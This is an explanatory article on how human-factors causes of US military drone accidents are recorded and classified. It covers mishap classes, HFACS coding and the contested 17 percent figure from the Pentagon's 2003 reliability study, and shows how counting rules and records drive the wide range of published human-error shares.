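# Human-factors causes in accidents of uninhabited military aircraft, and the limits of the statistics

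## How military drone accidents are recorded and given causes

Uninhabited military aircraft, better known as drones, fly with nobody on board. Armed forces use them for surveillance and, since the early 2000s, for air strikes. The US Air Force prefers the name remotely piloted aircraft because a crew on the ground flies most of the larger ones over a radio or satellite link. For much of their history, drones have crashed far more often than crewed aircraft, and investigators have tried to work out how many of the crashes were caused by people and how many by machinery. Human factors is the field that studies how people work with machines, procedures and one another. In an accident report, a human-factors cause may be something a person did or failed to do, or a condition, such as fatigue or a confusing display, that made a mistake more likely.

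*A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a review for the Federal Aviation Administration, cites estimates that human error plays a part in 70 to 80 percent of accidents to crewed aircraft. For military drones, published studies, nearly all of them American, have put the share anywhere from 17 to 79 percent. This spread is partly due to real differences between aircraft, and partly to how the armed services record accidents and how researchers later count them.

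### Six aircraft and how crews fly them

Most of the studies concern six types of aircraft, which differ widely in size and price and even more in what the crew does. The details in the table come from Williams and describe the aircraft as they were in the early 2000s, when the Reaper was still called the Predator B.

| Aircraft | Operator | Weight and price | Take-off and landing | In flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
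| Pioneer | Navy, Marine Corps | 452 lb, $650,000 | External pilot, by hand; at sea, a launcher and a net | Pre-programmed waypoints, knob settings or a joystick in the control station |
| Hunter | Army | 1,600 lb, $1.2 million | External pilot, by hand | Knobs in the control station for altitude, heading and speed |
| Shadow | Army | 330 lb, $325,000 | Launcher; automated landing system | Computer menus in the control station |
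| Predator | Air Force | 2,250 lb, $2.4 million without sensors | Pilot in the control station, with joystick, pedals and a nose camera | The same controls, or autopilot |
| Reaper | Air Force | 10,000 lb, $6 million without sensors | As for the Predator | As for the Predator |
| Global Hawk | Air Force | 26,750 lb, $20 million | Pre-programmed | Pre-programmed; the crew monitors |

An external pilot stands beside the runway, watches the aircraft and steers it with a control box much like the ones hobbyists use for model planes. Moving the stick left turns the aircraft to the pilot's left as it flies away, but to the pilot's right as it comes back to land. External pilots of the Hunter and the Pioneer have to manage this reversal when the aircraft is lowest and slowest.

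The Shadow's designers removed the external pilot, but the crew in the ground control station now cannot see the aircraft during landing and get no picture from its sensors. They stop the engine when an observer outside reports that it has touched down. A Predator pilot sees through a forward camera with a 30-degree field of view. The Global Hawk's crew does very little steering because planners write the whole flight in advance, including taxiing. Once the planners have settled the targets, they need three to five weeks to write and check the plan.

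Williams concluded that crews command most of these aircraft more than they fly them. They issue an instruction and then check that the aircraft has accepted it. A Pioneer pilot can misjudge a landing flare, while the corresponding mistake with a Global Hawk might be a wrong number that a planner failed to catch a month earlier. Because of such differences, Williams declined to pool the six aircraft into one analysis. The same caution applies to any single figure for the share of drone accidents that involve human factors.

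### From wreck to record

When a drone is wrecked, a safety officer must first decide whether the event counts as a mishap, the military's word for a reportable accident. The rules for all the US services are in the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011). The department, since renamed the Department of War, last amended the instruction in 2019 and still includes it in *DoW Issuances*, the official list of current rules. A mishap is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness or property damage. The rules exempt damage from direct enemy action or from manoeuvring in response to hostile fire. A drone that an enemy shoots down should therefore stay out of the accident statistics, although the Navy list that Williams used for the Pioneer included five losses to enemy action.

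The officer then picks a category. An aviation mishap counts as a "flight" mishap if somebody intended the aircraft to fly and it suffered reportable damage. If a towing crew drives a drone into a hangar door, the officer records a ground operations mishap because nobody intended the drone to fly. A study limited to flight mishaps will leave out such an accident.

The mishap then gets a severity class. A Class A mishap causes a death or permanent total disability, destroys an aircraft other than a small drone, or does at least $2.5 million in damage. A Class B mishap causes a permanent partial disability, puts three or more people in hospital as inpatients, or does at least $600,000 but less than $2.5 million in damage. These dollar figures have applied since October 2019, though the printed instruction still lists the older thresholds of $2 million and $500,000. Classes C and D cover lesser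 damage and injury. Officials can reclassify a mishap when they get better cost estimates.

The cost of the damage usually determines the class of a drone accident, because nobody is on board to be hurt. A Shadow costs $325,000, so even a total loss falls short of Class B unless the accident also injures someone or damages something else. Repairable damage to a Reaper can reach Class A. Studies of Class A mishaps are therefore weighted towards large, expensive Air Force aircraft and include few of the small ones that soldiers launch from a rail.

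The services compare safety over time with a mishap rate:

mishap rate = (number of mishaps ÷ flight hours) × 100,000

The Naval Safety Command's *Class 'A' Aviation Mishaps* (2026) lists 13 Class A mishaps, crewed and uninhabited together, for the fiscal year up to 11 August 2026. The rate was 2.09 per 100,000 flight hours, which implies about 622,000 hours flown. On the same date a year earlier, the count was 10 and the rate 1.55, so three more mishaps, with slightly fewer hours, raised the rate by a third. Rates for small fleets vary far more. The Pioneer drone had logged a little over 20,000 hours by the early 2000s, and in 20,000 hours each accident adds 5 to the rate.

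A mishap rate and a human-factors share can move in opposite directions, so a high share may reflect reliable engines as much as careless pilots. Suppose a fleet has ten accidents from crew error and ten from engine failure in every 100,000 hours. The rate is 20 and the human-factors share is 50 percent. If better engines halve the engine failures, the rate falls to 15 and the share rises to 67 percent, although the crews fly as well as before.

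### Two investigations of the same crash

The Department of Defense instruction requires a safety investigation of every Class A, B and C mishap. Many of the serious ones also get a legal investigation by a separate group. The Army calls this a "legal accident" investigation, the Navy calls it a "JAGMAN" investigation, and the Air Force calls it an "accident investigation", run by an Accident Investigation Board.

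Safety investigations are meant only to prevent future accidents. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021), legal investigations serve every other purpose, and the rules for "aircraft" expressly cover uninhabited ones. To get honest answers quickly, the military treats much of a safety report as privileged, and investigators can explicitly promise witnesses confidentiality. Nobody may use the privileged material for discipline or to decide a lawsuit, or obtain it through a freedom-of-information request. The privilege also covers the investigators' own findings, causes and recommendations, which researchers most want. A service's safety centre can release these after removing identifying details, and the services may release the findings of reports on accidents more than 30 years old.

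According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019), an Accident Investigation Board gathers evidence for litigation, claims and disciplinary action, and produces a report for the public, Congress and the families of the dead. The report contains a summary of facts and the board president's opinion on what caused the accident. A senior commander approves the report, but the approval certifies only that it meets the legal requirements, and the commander may disagree with the opinion.

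One crash can have two official accounts of its cause, written by different people for different purposes. The safety investigators give the legal board their factual, unprivileged evidence but not their conclusions. A pilot who expects confidentiality from the safety investigators and possible punishment from the legal board has a reason to be more candid with the investigators, and this probably sometimes affects how much human error each group finds. Outside researchers have usually had only the legal board's public account.

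Public reports are also less complete for badly damaged drones than for destroyed ones. A legal investigation is optional when a Class A mishap damages only government property, as is normal when an uncrewed aircraft hits a runway. It is compulsory if the aircraft is lost, if the military expects a lawsuit or disciplinary action, or if the public is likely to take a strong interest.

Researchers inside the system can use the services' safety databases. *Fatigue-related aviation mishaps* (Gaines, Morris and Gunzelmann, 2020) describes the Air Force database, AFSAS, which the Air Force Safety Center launched in March 2007 and which holds reportable aviation mishaps back to October 1979. Researchers with less access assign causes themselves from whatever material the services give them. For the Air Force, Williams had mostly executive summaries of 15 Class A mishaps from the public website.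 Much of his other material was single sentences about individual accidents, partly because the Army and Navy had, until shortly before his study, investigated drone accidents as vehicle accidents.

He sorted each accident into one or more broad groups (human factors, maintenance, aircraft failure, unknown), then divided the human-factors accidents by type, such as display design or procedural error. He relied on the causes stated in the reports, the opinions of safety-centre staff and his own judgement. He was open about this, and one-sentence records left him few alternatives. But a mechanical failure is much easier to describe in one sentence than a confusing menu, so classifications based on such short records probably miss human factors more often than they wrongly include them.

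### HFACS: four levels of human cause

Many of the studies sort human causes with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS. Scott Shappell and Doug Wiegmann developed it, and the US Navy first used it for aviation accidents, according to *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2024), an article in the online aviation-safety reference SKYbrary. They based it on the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents. In this model, an organisation has several layers of defence, such as training, supervision, equipment and an alert crew. Each layer has holes, like a slice of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason separated active failures, the last things an operator does or fails to do before the accident, from latent failures, which may go unnoticed in the organisation for years.

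The Naval Safety Center's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, an early guide for investigators, called it simplistic to attribute an accident to "aircrew error", since no accident has a single cause. Many drone statistics are hard to reconcile with that view because they give each accident one cause.

HFACS has four levels. Investigators normally start from the act closest to the crash and work upwards.

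**Unsafe acts** are what the operator did or failed to do. The military divides them into errors and known deviations, which earlier versions of its classification system called violations. For example, a pilot who reaches for one switch and hits the one that stops the engine has made an error, while skipping a checklist to save time, despite knowing it is required, is a known deviation.

**Preconditions** explain why the operator acted that way. They include fatigue, distraction and poor crew communication, as well as the equipment. If a control station doesn't show that the autopilot is off and the pilot assumes it is on, the display is a precondition of the pilot's error.

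**Unsafe supervision** covers decisions by a unit's leaders that contribute to an accident, even when those leaders are not flying the aircraft. For example, a squadron commander might assign a landing to a crew that has not practised one for months.

**Organisational influences** come from higher up, in headquarters, training commands and the offices that buy equipment. The Air Force Safety Center counts incorrect, incomplete or insufficient training programmes in this category. Other examples would be a course that never has students practise an engine failure, or a decision to buy a control station with a known display fault without fixing the fault.

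The US military's version adds a fifth layer of detail, the nanocodes, under these levels. The version that O'Connor (2008) evaluated in *HFACS with an Additional Layer of Granularity* had 147 nanocodes, each with a short label and a definition. For example, AE107, "Rushed or Delayed a Necessary Action", is an unsafe act in which the operator took a necessary action too early or too late. PE205 is a precondition in which the design, logic or reliability of an automated system hurt the operator's performance.

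The Department of Defense now uses *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022), which the services' joint safety council approved for the whole department. The Air Force switched from version 7.0 on 1 April 2023, according to Mehringer's *Department of the Air Force transition to DoD HFACS 8.0 early April* (2023). The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Coast Guard and Air Force safety organisations share an agreement on collecting human-factors data, the Naval Safety Command's *Policy on the Collection and Analysis of Mishap Human Factors Data*, which has version 8.0 attached. Nearly all the drone studies predate version 8.0 and used earlier versions.

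The change of version affects comparisons between old and new figures. The Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) Handbook Version 8.0* classifies misreading an instrument (AE108) and misjudging altitude or closing speed (AE207) as unsafe acts. Both were previously preconditions, coded PC505 and PC504 respectively. An analyst who recoded an old set of accidents under version 8.0 would therefore find more unsafe acts and fewer preconditions in the same accidents.

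Some of the coding instructions also affect the totals. Investigators must attach at least one precondition to every unsafe act, so a finding that all crew-error accidents had preconditions is partly a product of the rule. They may use as many nanocodes as the evidence supports, so a diligent board will produce a longer list than a hurried one. If they blame the design of a control station, they must also identify the organisational failure behind it. In the Air Force, investigators cannot submit most reports without entering an HFACS code, according to The Mobility Forum's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System 8.0* (2024). This may raise the human-factors share in recent records, because investigators who have to fill a field tend to find something to put in it. Two investigators might also choose different codes for the same accident, and this concern was serious enough that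 the Air Force stopped coding minor ground mishaps in October 2015, as Burnham, of its safety centre, reported.

### One accident under three counting rules

Even if every accident were coded perfectly, the share attributed to human factors would still depend on the criteria a researcher used to decide which accidents to count.

A drone is flying away from its runway at 70 knots, 15,000 feet above the ground and 20 nautical miles out, when its engine stops. It can glide ten miles for each mile of height, or nearly 25 miles in total, so it can get home if the crew turns it round at once. Instead, they spend three minutes trying a restart that has no chance of working, while the drone glides another 3.5 miles in the wrong direction. It is now 23.5 miles from the runway but can glide only about 21, so it comes down more than two miles short.

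The dead engine is a material failure and gets no HFACS code. The late turn is an unsafe act, and AE107 fits it well. A board might add a precondition, such as fixation on the restart, and might also cite a supervisory or organizational cause if the unit had never trained the crew for this emergency. These codes are easy to assign, but a researcher will find it harder to put the whole accident in a single category.

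If any human involvement is enough to classify an accident as human-factors, this accident counts because the crew's delay contributed to it. If the researcher applies the same rule to machinery, the accident also counts as mechanical. Williams counted this way, and his percentages for several aircraft add up to more than 100.

Under a **main cause** rule, each accident gets one label. Two coders can read the same report and choose different labels without either making a mistake, because the choice depends on how they think about causes. If an engine failed and the crew then missed a chance to save the aircraft, a coder who looks for the event that started the emergency will choose the engine, while one who looks for the last chance to save the aircraft will choose the crew.

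Under a rule of **sole cause**, the accident counts as neither human nor mechanical, because the engine failed but a prompt crew would still have landed safely. It is either left out of both columns or put in a mixed one.

In a hypothetical set of ten accidents, crew error alone caused two, mechanical failures that the crew could do nothing about caused four, and the other four resemble the failed glide.

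| Counting rule | Human-factors share | Mechanical share |
|---|---|---|
| Any involvement | 60% | 80% |
| Main cause | 20% to 60%, depending on the coder | 40% to 80% |
| Sole cause | 20% | 40% |

The human-factors share triples between the strictest rule and the loosest, with no change in the accidents, the reports or the facts.

Classifications also differ in whose mistakes they count as human factors. Williams gave the example of an engine that stops because a technician did not check the oil before the flight. He classified such cases as maintenance and reserved human factors for the flight crew. The Department of Defense handbook applies to every military occupation, so a technician who skips an inspection step has committed an unsafe act, just as a pilot might. With that definition, and under the rule that counts any human involvement, this would count as a human-factors accident even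 if the crew had turned for home at once and the aircraft had not made it back.

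## The Pentagon's 2003 reliability study and its figure of 17 percent

The lowest of the well-known human-factors shares, 17 percent, comes from the *UAV Reliability Study* (2003) by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. UAV stands for unmanned aerial vehicle, then the usual term for a drone. Norris reported in *Flight International* shortly before the study was published that the office wanted drones to be able to fly in ordinary US airspace. For that, it needed to know how often they failed and what danger they posed to people on the ground. The US military fleet had passed 100,000 flight hours in 2002, after 17 years.

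The Pentagon's analysts sorted failures of the Predator, Pioneer and Hunter into five groups. Propulsion accounted for 37 percent, flight controls for 26, human factors for 17, communications for 11 and everything else for 9. They noted that human error was the main cause of roughly 85 percent of accidents in crewed aviation. The difference between the two human-error figures does not show that taking the pilot out of the aircraft eliminated most pilot error.

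### Five sets of records, one average

The Department of Defense summarised the study in *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002), its 25-year plan for drones, and gave separate percentages for early and later versions of the Predator and Pioneer.

| Aircraft | Records used | Propulsion | Flight control | Communications | Human and ground | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Predator | Deployment in Hungary, 1996–97 | 23% | 39% | 11% | 16% | 11% |
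| Later Predator | January 1997 to June 2002 | 53% | 23% | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Early Pioneer | Gulf War deployment, 1990–91 | 29% | 29% | 19% | 18% | 5% |
| Later Pioneer | Marine squadrons, late 1990s | 51% | 15% | 13% | 19% | 2% |
| Hunter | June 1994 to July 2001 | 29% | 21% | 4% | 29% | 17% |

The well-known figure of 17 percent is an unweighted average of the five figures in the "human and ground" column, so each row counts equally regardless of flight hours. The early Predator's 16 percent, which represents about ten events among 62 disrupted missions, counts as much as the later Predator's 2 percent, which covers every aborted mission over five and a half years. Predators had flown more than half the hours in the study, nearly all of them in the later version, so an average weighted by flight hours would be lower than 17 percent.

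An update in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) also gave 17 percent, but the figure was less stable than this suggests. The Hunter's share had dropped from 29 percent to 7, which happened to offset the addition of the Shadow to the list at 38 percent.

The analysts also compared their results with those of Israel Aircraft Industries, which had attributed 22 percent of failures in the Israeli fleet to human and ground causes. They found the two distributions of failure causes remarkably similar. But the same company had designed the Pioneer and the Hunter, so the similarity is weak evidence about drones in general.

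### Aborted missions counted as accidents

The percentages in the table describe failures that made crews abort or cancel a mission, and few of those ended in a crash. The later Predator had a failure about every 55 flight hours and a Class A mishap about every 3,200, or nearly 60 failures for each serious accident. A dead radio link that kept an aircraft on the ground could count as a communications failure.

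Aborted missions are a particularly poor guide to crew error. A pilot who completes a long surveillance flight and then wrecks the aircraft on the runway has not aborted the mission. Many of the accidents caused by human error happened during take-off and landing, according to the Defense Science Board's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles and Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles* (2004), a report by a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon. The 2003 study may therefore have missed a good part of them.

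Human and ground causes made up 2 percent of the later Predator's failures up to mid-2002. FlightGlobal reported that researchers from the Air Force and the simulator company CAE later counted 15 serious Predator accidents between 1997 and 2003 and blamed 12 on mechanical trouble. That leaves up to three, or 20 percent, for all other causes, including crew error. The comparison is rough, because the periods don't match exactly and three accidents are very few, but it shows that a cause's share of aborted missions can't be used as its share of crashes.

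Other choices in the study pushed the 17 percent up or down. The "human and ground" group included faults in computers and other ground equipment, which inflates the figure as a measure of human error. The analysts left weather out as a cause, which raises every other share. The five groups add up to 100 percent, so each failure evidently got a single label, and human errors that made a mechanical failure worse could go uncounted.

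Later accounts included little of this. The Defense Science Board reprinted the percentages, with slightly different rounding, in a table of "Causes of UAV Mishaps" that changed the label "Human/Ground" to "Human Error". Adams (2005), in an article for Aviation Today, reported that human error was involved in 17 percent of drone mishaps and compared this with other studies' estimates of 34 to 51 percent. The original figure was a share of mission failures, each given only one label, but it was now presented as the share of accidents with any human involvement.

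### Two explanations for the gap

The study offered two explanations for the difference between 17 and 85 percent. Automation may leave people with less to do and so fewer chances to make mistakes. Or people may make mistakes as often as in crewed aircraft, but drones break down so much more often that human error accounts for a smaller share of accidents.

A little algebra helps to separate the two. Let *h* be the number of accidents caused by human error per 100,000 flight hours, and *m* the number caused by mechanical failure. If every accident has one cause and there are no other causes, then:

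human-factors share = *h* ÷ (*h* + *m*)

Suppose that crew error causes 2 accidents per 100,000 hours in both a crewed fleet and a drone fleet. If mechanical failure causes another 0.35 per 100,000 hours in the crewed fleet, the human share is 2 ÷ 2.35, or 85 percent. If it causes another 9.8 in the drone fleet, the human share there is 2 ÷ 11.8, or 17 percent. A low share therefore does not show that drone crews err less, because the whole difference here comes from mechanical failure.

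Automation alone cannot explain the 17 percent. If the drones were as reliable as the crewed aircraft, with *m* at 0.35, automation would have to cut *h* from 2 to about 0.07. The drones would then have only about 0.4 accidents per 100,000 hours in total, far fewer than the crewed fleet. Their actual lifetime accident rates were at least ten times the rate that the Defense Science Board gave for the F-16 fighter, so mechanical failure must explain a large part of the gap.

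The automation explanation also fits these aircraft poorly. Pilots landed all three types by hand, and the average did not include the pre-programmed Global Hawk. General Charles Krulak, then head of the Marine Corps, blamed the Pioneer's high accident rate on its lack of automatic take-off, landing and mission functions. Automation may still have prevented some errors in cruise flight, but the study did not measure this.

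The human and ground share of failures is a poor measure of how often people err, as the study's own Pioneer figures show. Between the early and later versions of the aircraft, that share rose from 18 to 19 percent, while the average time between failures rose from 9.1 hours to 28.6. If both figures cover the same events, human and ground failures fell by about two-thirds, from about 20 per 1,000 flight hours to fewer than 7.

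The Predator's propulsion failures increased both as a share of all failures and in frequency. Their share rose from 23 to 53 percent after the Air Force adopted a more powerful engine. The roadmap cautioned that engine failures had not necessarily increased, since other parts of the aircraft had become more reliable. Such improvements can raise propulsion's share without any increase in engine failures, but the same calculation gives about 7 propulsion failures per 1,000 hours for the early Predator and nearly 10 for the later one.

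### Human-error accidents per flight hour

Comparing crews requires the rate of human-error accidents, which is the total accident rate multiplied by the share attributed to human error. The next table gives this rate for the three drones, based on their lifetime accident rates, and for the F-16, based on the Defense Science Board's rate. All rates are per 100,000 flight hours.

| Aircraft | Accident rate | Assumed human share | Implied human-error accidents |
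|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 3 | 85% | 2.6 |
| Predator | 32 | 17% | 5.4 |
| Hunter | 55 | 17% | 9.4 |
| Pioneer | 334 | 17% | 57 |

On these assumptions, human error caused about twice as many accidents per hour in the Predator as in the F-16, and more than 20 times as many in the Pioneer. The Predator's rate would match the F-16's if human error caused about 8 percent of Predator accidents.

The last column is only illustrative, because it applies to each aircraft an average of aborted missions across different aircraft. The later Predator's own figures, a rate of 31 and a share of 2 percent, give a result of 0.6, well below the F-16's. Using the 20 percent share suggested by the crash records gives about 6. The table shows that a 17 percent share is compatible with more human-error accidents per hour than in crewed flying, but not how many there were.

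The comparison also depends on the period chosen. Two years later, the Office of the Secretary of Defense put the Predator's lifetime accident rate at 20 and the F-16's at 4.1. With the same percentages, the human-error rate is 3.4 for the Predator and 3.5 for the F-16. After three Hunters crashed within three weeks in 1995, the Army and its contractor reworked the parts that kept failing, and the Hunter's accident rate fell from 255 to 16. If 17 percent of those accidents were due to human error, the human-error rate would be 2.7, close to the F-16's.

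A Pioneer cost less than the Navy's Class A threshold of $1 million, so the Pioneer losses in these "Class A" figures were really Class B, although the aircraft were still wrecked. The Pioneer's rate of 334 is also based on very few flight hours.

Accident rates per flight hour may also make drones look safer than they are. If many human-error accidents happen during take-off and landing, the crew of an aircraft that stays up for 15 hours has few opportunities to have one. A fighter pilot on short training flights lands much more often in the same number of hours. The Predator would probably compare less well with the F-16 if accidents were counted per landing.

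The roadmap also compared the drones with general aviation (private and other non-airline civil flying), for which it gave a rate of about 1 Class A mishap per 100,000 hours. This looks like a rate for fatal accidents. In those years, US investigators recorded a little over one fatal accident per 100,000 hours of general aviation, and more than six accidents of all kinds. The F-16 is a better comparison because the military classifies F-16 and drone accidents under the same system.

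### Where the crewed figures come from

The 85 percent figure for crewed aircraft is also questionable. Elsewhere in the same roadmap, the Pentagon attributed 70 percent of non-combat aircraft losses to human error and added that error contributed to a large share of the rest, but it cited no source. Williams took his range of 70 to 80 percent from a 2003 work by Wiegmann and Shappell. That range covers accidents that "implicate" human error, a looser test than whether error was the main cause.

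The main-cause figure should be the lower of the two, but it is higher, at 85 percent. The figures probably describe different sets of accidents, or someone used "main cause" loosely. The roadmap's wording suggests how that loose usage could have arisen. If human error is the main cause of 70 percent of losses and contributes to half of the remaining 30 percent, it is involved in 85 percent altogether.

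The 17 percent figure for drones comes from a rule of one label per failure. If the figure for crewed aircraft includes accidents in which human error was only one of several causes, part of the gap between the two is a difference in counting. That difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since even at 70 percent the crewed share is four times the drone share, and the drones did have a great many mechanical failures.

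### Simulators, automatic landings and better records

The study's percentages were more useful for deciding which repairs to pay for first than for judging crews. Propulsion and flight controls caused 63 percent of the failures, so better engines and control motors were likely to save the most missions. Dyke Weatherington, the Pentagon official who presented the findings to Norris, said that the military had "cut corners" to make drones cheaper.

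For human and ground failures, the analysts proposed three remedies, in order of rising cost and complexity: better pilot training, automatic take-off and recovery, and improved synthetic vision. Synthetic vision is a computer-generated view of the terrain and runway that can show a pilot what a narrow camera picture leaves out. For training, the analysts pointed to the Predator, whose human and ground share of failures had fallen from 16 to 2 percent. They thought this might be largely due to greater use of simulators and to improvements that kept crews better informed, such as automatic weather updates in the control station and a radio link to distant air traffic controllers. One Predator operator credited a concerted training effort. The mean time between failures also rose, so human and ground failures became rarer, but nobody separated the effect of training from the effect of the new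 equipment.

The analysts also called for a common format for reliability data across the services, because they had found existing records inconsistent and sometimes inaccurate or incomplete. The Defense Science Board repeated this request in 2004 and wanted the services to investigate every Class A drone mishap under their established procedures.

The Board reprinted the 17 percent figure but did not treat human error as a minor problem. It found that many operators and maintenance staff left the service or moved to other jobs just as they became most proficient, and it called the resulting inexperience a significant contributor to accidents. It considered automatic take-off and landing systems proven, and noted that the Army had required one for its new tactical drone because of past losses of Hunters and Pioneers. The Predator still depended on a pilot to land it, and the Board concluded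 that the Pentagon was not adequately addressing the aircraft's known problems with its engine or with human error in take-offs and landings.

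## The Navy's Pioneer: one aircraft, several human-factors shares

In the Pentagon's reliability study, human and ground causes made up 18 or 19 percent of the Pioneer's failures, most of which were aborted missions. Researchers who counted accidents instead found human-factors shares from 28 to 62 percent. They often studied the same accidents, so much of this range must come from differences in their records and counting rules.

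In his 1999 master's thesis, *Stochastic Modeling of Naval Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Mishaps*, Marine Corps major Ferguson calculated that the Pioneer had suffered 385 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours since 1986, compared with about two for the Navy's crewed aircraft. He treated every destroyed Pioneer as a Class A mishap. His thesis also describes two earlier counts, one by Schmidt and Parker at the Naval Safety Center in 1995 and one by Seagle, who applied HFACS to the same kind of records in 1997. The highest human-factors share comes from a 2005 study of all the services by Tvaryanas and colleagues, which included 127 Navy and Marine Corps accidents.

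| Study | Period | Accidents | Records | Counting rule | Human-factors share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Parker | 1986–93 | 107 or 170 | Naval Safety Center files | Main cause, or any human element | About a third, or over 50% |
| Seagle | 1986–97 | 203 | Investigation reports | Any human cause | 50.7% |
| Seagle | 1986–97 | 203 | Investigation reports | Aircrew or supervisory cause | 43.3% |
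| Ferguson | Fiscal 1986–98 | 223 | Investigation reports, many very brief | Any human cause | 39% |
| Ferguson | Fiscal 1993–98 | 93 | Fuller investigation reports | Any human cause | 59.1% |
| Williams | 1986–2002 | 239 | Brief summaries | Overlap allowed, but none recorded | 28% |
| Tvaryanas and colleagues | Fiscal 1994–2003 | 127 | Safety-centre records | Any human cause, including organisational ones | 62.2% |

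The first row has two sets of figures because accounts of Schmidt and Parker's work disagree. Ferguson gives 107 accidents, with human error behind nearly a third and engine, electrical or mechanical failure behind 59 percent. Other accounts give 170 accidents, with human elements in more than half. Somebody may have swapped the last two digits of the accident count, although Ferguson's own list reaches exactly 170 at the end of fiscal 1995. The two human-factors shares are easier to reconcile. Ferguson cites the study for both "nearly one-third" and "half", and the lower figure comes from a chart that gives each accident only one cause.

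### Fuller reports and fewer breakdowns

Until October 1992 the Navy kept its drones outside its aviation safety programme. Accident reports from those years tended to list the cause as pilot error, an electrical fault or a mechanical fault, with little further detail. Ferguson could link 32 of the 130 accidents from this period (25 percent) to human factors, but could not assign any of the 32 to a particular HFACS level. Using fuller reports from the next six years, he found human factors in 55 of 93 accidents.

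He concluded that reporting had become more detailed and that human-factors accidents had not become more frequent. His flight-hour figures suggest a second reason for the higher share. Accidents involving equipment failure fell from about 12 per 1,000 flight hours in the early period to fewer than 6 in the later one, while recorded human-factors accidents rose from 4.2 to 5.6. If the human-factors rate had stayed at 4.2, about 41 such accidents would have been recorded in the later period, which is still 44 percent of that period's 93 accidents. The drop in equipment failures could therefore account for more than half of the rise from 25 to 59 percent, even without any improvement in the reports.

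Ferguson found that the detail in even the later reports depended on who had written them, and that an officer who knew HFACS usually covered what an analyst would need. He was reassured that he, Seagle, and Schmidt and Parker had each coded the accidents separately and had all found human error in roughly half. But Schmidt was Ferguson's thesis adviser, and the three analyses used many of the same reports, so a cause that the investigators had missed in those reports would not appear in any of the three.

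### Where the human causes stop

The share of Ferguson's 93 Pioneer accidents attributed to human factors depends heavily on which human causes an analyst includes. Ferguson could give one accident several codes, which covered unsafe acts by the operator, unsafe conditions (now called preconditions) and unsafe supervision.

| Human causes included | Accidents | Share of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts only | 35 | 38% |
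| Unsafe acts or conditions | 47 | 51% |
| Unsafe acts or supervision | 52 | 56% |
| Any human factor | 55 | 59% |

So he found no unsafe act by an operator in 20 of the 55 human-factors accidents. Taking 59 percent as the share of accidents in which crews made mistakes would overstate that share by more than half.

Seagle's two figures differ for a similar reason. He found some human cause in 103 accidents, but it involved aircrew or supervision in only 88 of them. The other 15 presumably include mistakes by maintenance staff.

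The human-factors share also depends on the severity of the mishaps counted. Ferguson's list includes mishaps with as little as $10,000 of damage. Human factors played a part in 46 percent of his later Class A mishaps, the most severe, compared with 65 percent of Class B and 63 percent of Class C, so counting only Class A would have lowered his figure from 59 percent to 46. One likely reason is that an engine failure in flight often destroys the aircraft, while a bad landing may only damage it.

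Organisational causes are harder to count. Ferguson wrote at some length about the Pioneer units' standing within naval aviation. Pilots saw a drone posting as a mark against them, and officers left after one tour, so usually everyone in charge, including the commanding officer, was new to the work. The first enlisted operators came from any trade, and the units had advertised for people whose hobby was flying model aircraft. But Ferguson had no code for organisational causes, which he thought investigators could rarely tie to a specific accident. Tvaryanas and colleagues used a version of HFACS that has one, so they could count an accident as human-factors on the basis of organisational causes alone.

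Human and mechanical causes can be hard to separate when rain damages a Pioneer. Israel Aircraft Industries had designed the aircraft for dry country, with electronics that were not waterproof and a laminated wooden propeller that came apart in moisture. If rain gets into the electronics and the aircraft crashes, one analyst will record an electrical failure, while another can call it a human failure because the HFACS categories that Ferguson described put inadequate design under unsafe supervision.

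### How Williams arrived at 28 percent

Williams gives the lowest human-factors share based on accidents. He sorted accidents into broad categories, then sorted those involving human factors by type of problem, relying partly on his own judgement. He adapted both lists to each aircraft, and for the Pioneer he added a category for enemy action and problem types such as landing error. An accident could count under two categories, for example if a part failed and the display did not warn the crew properly. He kept maintenance separate from human factors partly because he thought it deserved its own study.

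For the Pioneer he had a list of 239 accidents, each with a date, place, severity level and brief description. He put 156 under aircraft, 68 under human factors, and 5 each under maintenance, enemy action and unknown. His method allowed an accident to count in more than one category, but these counts add up to exactly 239, so he evidently found no overlap. The 28 percent for human factors is therefore in practice a main-cause figure. By contrast, at least 18 of Ferguson's 93 accidents involved both a human factor and an equipment failure.

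Counting maintenance accidents separately explains very little of the low share, since adding the five maintenance accidents to the human ones raises it only from 28 to 31 percent. The brief accident descriptions probably matter more, because a summary that reads "engine failure" would leave out that a technician forgot the oil or that a crew reacted too late. Williams also found no display or alarm problems in the Pioneer's 68 human-factors accidents, although he found both in the Army's much shorter list of Hunter accidents. It is more likely that the Pioneer had such problems and nobody recorded them than that it had none.

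The lists don't match either. Williams's list covers about four more years than Ferguson's but has only 16 more accidents, although the fleet had been having about 15 a year. It also has fewer human-factors accidents, 68 against 87. Some of that gap must come from different judgements about the same accidents, and some may come from accidents that appear on only one list.

### Landing errors and reversed controls

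The counts agree more closely on which errors the crews made. Williams classified 46 of the 68 human-factors accidents (68 percent) as landing errors. Another 7 happened on take-off, 9 involved poor crew coordination and 6 involved decisions about weather. Landing errors caused 19 percent of all the accidents on his list, close to the 22 percent that Schmidt and Parker had found. The two sets of accidents overlap heavily, so the similar percentages are not independent confirmation, but a landing accident is also hard to misclassify, even from a one-line summary.

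Landing the Pioneer was difficult for the external pilot. On land, he had to make a small tailhook catch a cable on the runway. At sea, he flew the aircraft into a net across the ship's flight deck, a method that Ferguson called "tantamount to a controlled crash" and that often damaged the aircraft even when it worked. Ferguson coded 16 accidents over the whole period as failures of net recovery and counted them as equipment failures, though another analyst might have blamed the pilot for some of them.

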